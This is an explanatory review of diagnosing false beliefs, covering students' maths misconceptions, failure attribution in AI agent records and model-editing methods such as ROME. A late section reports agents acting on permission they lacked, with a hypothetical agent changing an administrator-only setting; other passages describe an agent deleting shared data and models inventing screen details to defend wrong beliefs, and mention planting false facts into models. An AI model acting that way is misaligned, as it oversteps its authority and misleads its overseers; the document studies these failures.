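The steps helped most of the models, though one small model did worse with them. The average gain on a different type of problem was only six percentage points, even though the steps recorded exactly how the program had reached its answer. Some failures may have come from weak mathematics rather than weak diagnosis, since the models solved only 65.7% of the problems when asked for the right answer. Stronger models might benefit more.

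In another test, Chen and colleagues described the misconception in words and asked the models to apply it. The models gave the expected wrong answer only 32.3% of the time, less often than when they had seen a single example. The two tests used somewhat different sets of problems, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that even a correct description of a misconception can be too vague to show how the student applies it. For instance, a reader who knows only that a student "adds inside the square root" can't predict what the student will do with √(*x*² − 25).

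Chen and colleagues propose training models on these faulty steps to improve their diagnosis, but Liu and colleagues found that training a model on a misconception can damage its other reasoning.

### What an explanation in words adds

A student's steps show what the student did, but a teacher may also want to know why. In 1988, the science educator David Treagust described a kind of test in which students give an answer and then their reason for it.

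Asking for the reason can reveal a misconception behind a *correct* answer. Suppose a teacher asks whether 0.6 or 0.35 is larger. A student who believes that shorter decimals are always larger will choose 0.6 and be right. If the student explains that 0.6 "has fewer digits", the teacher can spot the mistake before it produces a wrong answer, as it would when comparing 0.4 and 0.75. Many tests that ask for reasons provide a list to choose from, which makes marking easy but may suggest reasons the student never had. Having students write their own reasons avoids this problem, but someone has to interpret what they write.

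For *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (2025), Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues assembled 52,463 written explanations of answers to 15 mathematics questions. Most came from students on Eedi, a British learning platform, who chose an answer and then explained their choice. A language model produced the other 14,368 by paraphrasing students' explanations, so that the researchers would have enough examples of each misconception.

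Trained raters judged that 41% of the explanations were correct, that 27% showed evidence of a possible misconception, and that the remaining 32% or so fell into neither group. So a little less than half of the explanations that weren't correct showed such evidence (27% out of 59%). These figures don't show how common misconceptions are among students, because the researchers selected the questions and added the paraphrases.

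In one question, students had to calculate 2/3 × 5. In 23% of the explanations, the student turned 5 into 5/5 before multiplying, which gives 10/15. That equals 2/3, so the multiplication changed nothing. These explanations show the mistake very clearly, but the answer 10/15 was already a strong clue. Eedi's teachers also write wrong options to match known misconceptions where they can, so some explanations may reveal little more than the chosen answer does.

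Two raters independently coded 24% of the explanations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the question. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance. If two raters agree on 85% of explanations and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The reported range is high, although the researchers had dropped one question on which the raters agreed poorly.

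High agreement means that trained readers see the same misconception in the same words, but the student may still have reached the answer in some other way. To check, a researcher would need to test whether the misconception also predicts the student's answers to other problems, as Brown and VanLehn required of a bug.

A public competition based on the dataset ended in October 2025. Each program could suggest up to three labels for an explanation, and it scored 1 if the raters' label came first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. A high score therefore means that a program can predict trained raters' labels, which would save teachers a lot of reading, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right about the students.

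### Diagnosis from a conversation

A tutor who doubts a student's explanation can ask another question. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, tested whether language models could diagnose misconceptions from 922 tutoring conversations. They kept only conversations in which a tutor had estimated the chance of a particular misconception at 75% or 100%, so their system never had to recognise that a student had no misconception.

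The tutors had used 546 different labels, most of them only once. The system had a language model write down a likely misconception, searched for the labels closest in meaning, and then had a language model rank those labels. The best version used a fairly small model with extra training for the task. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation and all 546 labels at once worked poorly.

Labels with similar wording sometimes described different mistakes. In one case, the system's diagnosis was that a student thought the gradient of a line was its horizontal change, but the tutor's was that the student thought it was the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. These two mistakes need different corrections.

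Mitton and colleagues print one conversation with a student who chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor explains that squaring means multiplying a number by itself, and the student only asks for help, gives the number 49 and says "ok". The tutor labelled the mistake as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system diagnosed it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14, and nothing the student said favours either. The tutor could have learned more by asking for 7³ before explaining anything, since an answer of 21 would have supported the system's diagnosis.

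### How well people can report their own reasons

Explanations are useful for diagnosis only if students can tell what led them to their answers. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't.

Their evidence included a much older experiment by Norman Maier, which resembles the hint experiments on language models. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The hardest solution to find was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third of them said the swinging cord had helped, even under persistent questioning.

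In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In several of their comparisons, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Such explanations are plausible but possibly unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg define those terms.

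One objection is that many participants saw only one version of the situation. A shopper who sees the stockings in a single order can hardly detect the effect of their position. The experiments also focused on influences that people tend to overlook. They don't show that a student can't report that she subtracted 2 from 7.

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when people's reports of their own thoughts can be trusted. People report most accurately when they say their thoughts aloud during a task and report only what they are already paying attention to. Reports made straight after a short task can also be accurate. Reports become less reliable when people have to recall a task from long ago, or when a researcher asks why they did something they never thought about. Asking for reasons can also change how people do the task. Very familiar steps may become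 so automatic that people have nothing to report.

Written subtraction meets these conditions fairly well. A student who thinks aloud may say "seven take away two is five", which identifies the bug immediately. If her teacher asks a week later why she wrote 35, she may have to guess. The explanations on Eedi fall between these two cases, because students write them soon after a short problem, but in reply to a question about why they chose their answer.

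A student can also reject a correct account of her own reasoning. When PIXIE showed students a faulty method and asked whether they had used it, they often said no because the program's version was more detailed or used a different style. One rejected account differed from the student's own working only by an extra line showing both sides divided by 7. PIXIE then dropped the diagnosis and taught the correct method from the beginning. So a student's "no" is rather weak evidence against a diagnosis, at least when the program writes out more steps than the student does.

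### Whether it helps to correct the diagnosed error

A correct diagnosis helps a teacher only if it improves what she does next. The best-known test of this is *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students* (Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues, 1989). As Nicolson describes it, some human tutors identified the type of error a student had made and explained why it was wrong, while others explained the correct method without regard to the type of error, which the researchers called *reteaching*. Both groups of students did better than students who got no help, but neither approach was better than the other.

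Sleeman and colleagues concluded that a simple teaching program would work as well as one that diagnosed errors, at least for skills that consist mainly of rules and procedures. The result was awkward for a field that had spent more than ten years building diagnostic programs, including Sleeman's own PIXIE.

Nicolson got a more favourable result from a small experiment with a class of nine-year-olds in Sheffield. The children practised subtraction on a computer for two half-hour sessions. For half of them, the program responded to an error with a short message based on a diagnosis. The other half saw a message to try again, and the program normally explained the correct method only if they asked or made three errors on the same problem.

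The children who got diagnostic messages eliminated significantly more bugs. Their test scores also rose more (0.75 standard deviations compared with 0.30), but this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from a few children who had started with low scores, one of whom went from 5 to 30 out of 30.

Nicolson suggests several reasons why his result differs from that of Sleeman and colleagues. His messages were brief, whereas the tutors' explanations of algebra errors were long and left less time for teaching the correct method. His program also used a list of bugs drawn from children's earlier work with it.

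Nicolson's experiment also compared diagnosis with a weaker alternative. Sleeman's tutors taught the correct method to every student in the reteaching group, but Nicolson's other group often got only a request to try again. Some of the diagnostic messages were really instructions. When a child leaves out a carried 1 in an addition, the message immediately tells the child to remember to add it, without mentioning any false belief. The experiment is better evidence for prompt, specific help than for explaining misconceptions.

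### Why a correct diagnosis may add little

A diagnosis makes no difference if every misconception has the same remedy. In subtraction, a student who takes the smaller digit from the larger and a student who borrows without reducing the next column both need to learn how to borrow. A good lesson on borrowing corrects both mistakes, so a teacher may not need to know which one a student is making. In PIXIE, the diagnostic lesson differed from the ordinary lesson only by including a comment about the error, and both ended with the same demonstration of the correct method.

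A targeted lesson can also be worse than a general one when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose reteaching corrects 60% of students whatever their misconception. A targeted lesson corrects 75% of students who have the misconception it addresses, but only 40% of those who don't. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the targeted lesson succeeds with probability

0.75*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*).

This is more than 0.60 only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. The figures are invented, but a real program could easily fall short of such a threshold, because early ones couldn't diagnose about half of the children. A program can avoid some of the harm by reteaching whenever it is unsure, as PIXIE did.

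The student's mistake may also change before the correction can help. If she is improvising because she doesn't know which column to borrow from, a lesson about her latest improvisation won't teach her which one to use.

An old bug can return after a successful lesson. VanLehn cites a study by Lauren Resnick and Susan Omanson in which 60% of students went back to their faulty subtraction about four weeks after particularly thorough teaching. Teachers had also told him about students who solved dozens of problems correctly during a lesson and made the old mistakes a few weeks later.

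VanLehn's explanation is that the student keeps the faulty rule after learning the correct one, so she has two rules for the same situation. During the lesson, it is clear which one the teacher wants, but a later test may remind her more of when she learned the faulty rule. If this is right, a test at the end of the lesson can't show whether the correction has worked, and the student needs to practice choosing the correct rule in other settings.

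### Texts that state a misconception and refute it

Naming a misconception seems to help more when the lesson is about how the world works. A *refutation text* states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. For example, it might start with the belief that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun, then point out that the Earth is closest in January and explain how the tilt of its axis causes the seasons.

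In 2022, Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined 44 comparisons of refutation texts with other materials. Readers of refutation texts learned about 0.4 standard deviations more on average. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite several studies in which students learned more when teaching directly countered their misconceptions, including some about decimals.

These results are compatible with those of Sleeman and colleagues. A student who learns the correct way to solve an equation can see that it differs from her own method. But someone who reads that the Earth's axis is tilted may accept this and still believe that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, because nothing in the sentence about the tilt contradicts that belief, whereas the refutation contradicts it explicitly.

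Refutation texts don't require diagnosing individual readers. Everyone reads the same text, so the writer only needs to know which misconceptions are common. Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026), in *What Don't You Understand?*, looked for common misconceptions in online courses for medical students (3,802 enrolments). They found the topics on which students did worst, then asked language models to infer the misconceptions from the questions, the most popular wrong answers and the lecture transcripts. Experts rated the results as excellent, but this shows only that the proposed misconceptions were convincing.

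Parker and Zavala-Cerna also point out that students can find a topic hard because it is complex or abstract, without believing anything false about it. A refutation would not help those students much. They are more likely to need a clearer explanation or more practice.

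## Records of failed AI agents

An AI agent can leave a record of more than a hundred steps, containing its messages, its commands and their results. The first visible sign of trouble may come long after the mistake. *Failure attribution* means reading the full record of a failed task and identifying the earliest step whose error decided the outcome.

Suppose the agent wrongly concludes from the access log at step 3 that nobody else has used `tmp_march`, then deletes the folder at step 9. Correcting either step would have saved the survey data. Failure attribution identifies step 3 because the false belief first appears in the record there.

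### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of agents. In such a team, one agent might plan while others browse the web or read files. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

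The researchers then asked a language model to act as judge, in three ways:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the record in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

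The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original task. The short records have at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130.

| Method | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
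| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole record at once was the best way to find the agent, but on short records it was worse than guessing for finding the step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, averaged over runs with and without the correct answer. On the longest records, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

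Binary search resembles Shapiro's algorithmic debugging, but Shapiro assumed an oracle that is always right. Searching 64 steps takes six judgements, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would get all six right only about 53% of the time.

### Better judges and better methods

Newer models do much better with the same kind of question. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short records and 25% to 39% of long ones.

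Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small open models while the models read the records. One model named the right step in 13% of short records when asked step by step, while a probe on its activations found it in 48%. The researchers conclude that the models hold more information about the failures than their answers show. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures and the models had only a prompt, but the conclusion may still be right.

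Judges often choose a step after the one where the agent went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts can look worse than the original click.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, deal with this by linking the steps before judging them. Their method, DeFA, has a language model do the following:

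1. Link each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used.
2. List the steps that may have gone wrong.
3. Trace where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with its result.
4. For each plausible cause, ask whether a correct alternative was possible at that point, and whether it would have turned failure into success.

In one failure, the agents had to count the films that appeared in the top ten of both of two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered "five" at step 19, when the correct count was six. The table put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the second agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had.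 In this case, finding the step is enough to find the false belief, because anyone can compare the agent's list with the table.

With the open model GLM-5.2 as judge, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. The same model found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it read each whole record at once. DeFA's judge still only estimates what would have happened, without rerunning anything.

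### Inserted errors are easier to find

DeFA did better still on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the right step in 80.3% of 300 failures. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), the benchmark's builders made each failure by replaying a recorded run up to a chosen step and inserting one error, so they knew where the fault was.

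The difference is even larger for RecordRoute (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns from labelled failures to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain.

| Benchmark | Source of errors | Failures | Average steps per record | RecordRoute finds the step | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | 6,257 | 6 | 88.5% | 31.1% |
| CatchBench | Natural | 126 | 9 | 37.5% | 11.9% |
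| TraceElephant | Natural | 218 | 27 | 27.1% | 8.7% |

Some of this gap arises because RecordRoute had far more examples to learn from on Who&When Pro, and because TraceElephant's records are much longer. But RecordRoute's accuracy on inserted errors hardly fell when the researchers masked the content words, so it may recognise those errors more by their form than their meaning. On agent systems it hadn't seen in training, it found the faulty step in 49% of failures, about as often as always blaming the last step would. High scores on inserted errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will find an agent's own mistakes. Similarly, planted beliefs are probably easier to find than ordinary ones.

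Another disadvantage of testing a method on natural failures is that nobody knows for certain which step was decisive, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

### Why human annotators disagree

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, later reviewed 29 of the failures and considered the label doubtful in 14. They found three causes, which sometimes overlapped:

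- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of these, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the step the annotators had chosen.

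The doubtful labels substantially lowered the scores. GPT-5 matched the annotators' labels on 53% of the other 15 failures but only 7% of the doubtful ones, though both samples are very small.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tanjim and colleagues (2026) measured how much experts disagree about which steps helped cause a failure. Three experts independently reviewed 289 records and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one.

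The experts may still have agreed about the main fault in most cases. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would mark many minor ones that others let pass. But some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect them to search the web first, while another thinks it equally sensible to start by writing code.

Labels can remain doubtful even after annotators discuss them and agree. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes how three annotators labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Each record first went to one annotator, and the three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. If the first annotator was confident but wrong, the mistake would have come up only if a colleague happened to review that record.

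Annotators can probably agree more easily on false beliefs about facts than on bad strategies. Whether anyone else had written to `tmp_march` doesn't depend on how the engineer would have cleared the disk. Annotators could still disagree about whether that belief decided the outcome, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done without it.

### Running the task again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell whether a step caused a failure by reading the record. A step that appears in many failures may have caused them, or it may just be common in long records. They propose as a standard that investigators restore the agent's situation at the suspected point, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue.

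Restoring the situation exactly is difficult. In a test with simulated tool failures, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations and restored each one from an identical copy. At the higher failure rate, 20 of the 24 went differently from the original run because the saved copies left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tools failed. Someone who had also corrected a belief in those runs might have credited the correction with a change that would have happened anyway.

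Ma and colleagues tested suspected causes by rerunning tasks. Their system, DoVer, splits a record into separate attempts, has a model propose a faulty step in each, rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point, and runs the task from there. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the proposed causes and left the others undecided, for example when an agent didn't follow the new instruction.

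A successful rerun is good evidence that changing that step was enough, but weaker evidence that the original step contained the mistaken belief. A new plan can avoid the problem without correcting anything, as when an agent that can't read a calendar is told to use the search box. Ma and colleagues also found that several changes could each repair the same failure.

### Decisive wrong beliefs in visual puzzles

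The studies so far look for a faulty step, which may not contain a false belief. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for the belief itself. They built 125 interactive puzzles that a person solves by clicking and dragging, such as moving a sofa round a corner or marking where a falling block will land. People solved 94.1% of them, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

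The researchers then collected all 293 failed attempts by three open models on one version of the puzzles. They chose open models to be able to read their complete reasoning. In a sample they read by hand, each failure came from one wrong belief, typically a misreading of the screen. They called this the *decisive wrong belief* and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, trace it through every attempt.

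The mistaken belief appeared within the first two steps in 68% of the attempts, when the median attempt had used only 18% of its reasoning. The model questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. When it did switch to the correct belief, it was almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation, but in 36 of those it went back to its first belief. On the falling-block puzzle, for instance, a model calculated the correct landing place and stated it as its conclusion, then submitted its original choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

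In 74% of all failed attempts, the model reported details that were not on the screen, which made its belief seem to fit. In 66%, it relied on assumptions about how such puzzles usually work. Invented details were more common in the 36 attempts where the model had rejected a correct solution (86%) than in the 31 where it had never questioned its belief (55%). These inventions look like the stories Ou's models made up to defend an injected topic, but here the models had formed the false beliefs themselves.

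An engineer who reads only the end of such a record will find several false claims about the screen. If she corrects one, the model may produce another, because it generated them to support an earlier belief. The beginning of the record is more useful because the belief appears there before the model starts to justify it.

### How strong the evidence from the puzzles is

These results come close to what diagnosis needs, but a few features of the study make them less conclusive than they look. One is that it covers only failures, so the 293 attempts exclude any in which a model formed a wrong belief, gave it up and solved the puzzle. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how often reasoning corrects false beliefs in general.

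The idea that each failure has one decisive belief also came from the sample that the researchers read by hand. They built it into the instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model looked for one belief per attempt. One of the researchers checked 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels. This supports the labelling, but both the model and the researcher were judging from the record. To show that a belief caused a failure, someone would have to correct it and let the agent continue.

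Invented details also became more common as the reasoning got longer, appearing in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that long reasoning serves to justify the belief instead of checking it. Part of the increase may have simpler causes. A longer text has more room for at least one invention, and harder puzzles probably lead to longer texts.

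Other research supports the idea that models are less likely to correct their own claims. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A model that defends a false belief in its own reasoning might well reject it in someone else's, which is a reason to have a separate model review the record.

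### Whether knowing the location helps

Finding the faulty step is worth the effort only if it makes the error easier to repair. In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that language models were poor at locating their own reasoning errors but could correct them once told where they were (recounted in Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *HPFA*). Von Recum and colleagues have since shown that newer reasoning models locate the first wrong step much more reliably than GPT-4 did.

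Later evidence has supported the second half fairly well. Zhu and colleagues collected pairs of attempts at the same problem, one successful and one failed. They compared the two to find where the failed attempt went wrong, then replaced suspicious steps and let the model continue until a replacement led to the right answer. They then trained a small model on these cases to diagnose failed attempts without a successful one for comparison. When another model had low confidence in its answer, it received the small model's diagnosis and tried again. This improved its accuracy on maths and coding problems.

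Part of the small model's training rewarded it whenever its diagnosis led the other model to a correct answer. This makes sense for repairing errors, but a diagnosis that blamed the wrong step could still earn the reward by giving a useful hint about the solution.

Deng and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis also helps with later tasks, which is closer to correcting a general belief. They gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past failures into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with instructions written without the diagnoses. Each diagnosis gave the error's location, its type and an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the location contributed.

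### Agents that assume they have permission

Even an agent's developer can't always tell whether a false belief caused a bad action. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as giving them permission they did not have, and that the company had no satisfying explanation for this.

Suppose a colleague asks an agent to get a stalled job running again, and the agent changes a setting that only an administrator may change. The agent may have mistakenly believed that the request covered this. It may instead have known that it wasn't allowed to change the setting but aimed only to finish the job, or it may never have considered whether it was allowed. In all three cases, it could say afterwards, "I thought your request covered it."

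Telling the agent in advance that the setting is off limits wouldn't separate these explanations very well. If it then leaves the setting alone, it may have been honestly mistaken before, or it may be willing to exploit a vague instruction but not to break a clear one.

A more informative test would be to give a fresh copy of the agent the same request and ask, before it acts, which changes the request allows. If the agent lists the setting, but leaves it alone after being corrected, a false belief is the more likely explanation. If the agent says the setting is off limits and then changes it anyway, correcting its belief about permission won't help, because that belief was already correct.

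## Correcting a false belief inside a language model

Suppose the investigation of `tmp_march` has shown the engineer that the agent misread the access log because its model believes such logs go back to the day a folder was created, when they cover only seven days. She wants to replace that belief for every future conversation and leave the model's other beliefs alone. This is belief editing, which most researchers call model editing or knowledge editing.

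### How ROME rewrites a fact

Much of the later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the activations at each word separately. To find out which parts recall a fact, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, three times on each of 1,000 statements:

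1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Keep the noise but restore one of the recorded activations, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward parts.

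Meng and colleagues therefore treated a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the layer's weights turn it into a value, another list of numbers that carries what the model knows about the subject. ROME changes the weights so that one key returns a new value:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*).

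- *W* is the layer's table of weights before the edit, and *W*<sub>new</sub> is the table after it.
- *k* is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with its name.
- *v* is the new value. The researchers search for one that makes the model give the new answer without changing its idea of what kind of thing the subject is.
- *C* summarises which keys the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. *C*<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse, which steers the change away from patterns that many other keys share.
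- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, *Wk*, scaled so that the edited layer returns exactly *v*.
- The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row.

This change disturbs the stored values less, in total squared error, than any other change that makes *k* return *v*, but it can still disturb them. The value for any other key *q* changes by Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*q*, which grows with the overlap between the two keys. In the simplest case, where *C* makes no difference and every key has length 1, the value for a key whose overlap with *k* is 0.1 changes a tenth as much as the value for *k*.

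In 7,500 test edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new statement, reduced that figure to 40.4%.

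These edits replaced true beliefs with false ones, the reverse of what the engineer needs. They also worked in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle did not change its output about landmarks in Seattle. An edited model may also generate false support for its new belief. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

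The old belief may also survive. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts at once, work by changing the model's attention so that it doesn't retrieve the old fact, which remains in the network. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a related failure, "epistemic dissonance", in which a response asserts the new fact, then denies it and ends with a different answer.

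### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether an edit works best in the layer where the model stores the fact. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they used Meng's noise-and-restore method to measure how much each layer contributed, then edited the fact at different layers.

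The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact explained only another 0.1%. At the layer ROME normally edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger traces there.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor for other measures of success, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override the ones that store it.

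"Location" here means a place in the network, whereas localisation in diagnosis means working out whether the agent was wrong about the access log, the script or the backup. Knowing that the access log was the problem doesn't tell the engineer which layer to edit, and finding the layer that recalls how long access logs last wouldn't tell her whether that belief caused the deletion. The mismatch is less of a problem for her than it first appears, because she can correct a belief without knowing where the model stores it.

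### Whether the correction reaches other conclusions

The engineer mainly wants the model to realise that an access log can't rule out a file that someone added last month, not just to say "seven days" when someone asks about the logs. Researchers call such consequences of an edit *ripple effects*, and often test them with questions that combine the edited fact with one the model already knew. If an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, for example, the model should be able to name the head of state of her country.

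The table shows results for questions of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026). CaKE adds training on practice questions written by another language model, and LEGIBLE is Shi's own method. The last two columns show how many other facts the model still got right after the edit, out of those it had known before.

| Method | Questions combining the new fact with an old one | Same kind of fact about other subjects | Unrelated facts |
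| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit, questions about the original facts | 54% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| CaKE | 27% | 39% | 82% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% | 92% |

Fine-tuned models could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. Shi argues that they fail to use it because fine-tuning teaches them a word to say, but they must represent "her country" internally as Japan to answer the second step of the question. After fine-tuning, the activations at that phrase were no closer to the model's usual representation of the new country than before. Replacing only these activations with that representation raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. LEGIBLE trains the model to produce this representation itself.

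Editing with ROME has a similar weakness. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, from about 16% to about 32%. But models edited this way wrote less naturally and made more mistakes about other subjects.

Shi's tests required a short answer with no written reasoning. An agent that first writes "the log covers seven days" can refer back to that sentence as it continues, so it may use an edited fact better than these scores suggest.

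Direct weight edits look less promising when judged by a model's later actions. Slocum and colleagues tried to plant false facts with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, by breaking each fact's description into single-sentence edits. The model often picked up one aspect of the fact but seldom used it in practical tasks, unlike models trained on synthetic documents. This was a harder task than the one AlphaEdit was designed for, since each planted fact had many parts, but beliefs behind bad actions may often have many parts too.

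### Damage from one edit and from many

The table also shows that correcting one belief can damage others. After fine-tuning on a single case, the model got wrong more than half of the similar facts it had known. Even for LEGIBLE, the figure was about a third. An engineer who corrected the model's belief about access logs this way might also make it wrong about how long the company keeps backups.

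AlphaEdit does much better on this measure, preserving 93% to 99% of other facts in Shi's tests. It restricts each change to directions that the keys of other stored facts hardly use. But models edited with it correctly answered only 2% to 12% of questions that referred to the edited subject indirectly.

Small disturbances can add up when an engineer makes many corrections. Each ROME edit slightly shifts the values for overlapping keys, and the next edit starts from the shifted weights. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, gradually at first and then abruptly. Shi's main figures don't show whether newer methods avoid this, because each case started from a fresh copy of the model. In another test, Shi taught Llama-3-8B 20 facts about fictional people at once. The model answered 49% of the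 two-step questions correctly after training with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% after fine-tuning, but this test measured how well it used the new facts, not what it forgot.

### Putting the correction in the prompt

The engineer could leave the weights unchanged and add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions: "Access logs cover only the last seven days." This takes almost no effort and is easy to undo. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models often abandoned claims from a prompt when challenged, but this is less of a problem when the correction is true, because there should be fewer good arguments against it.

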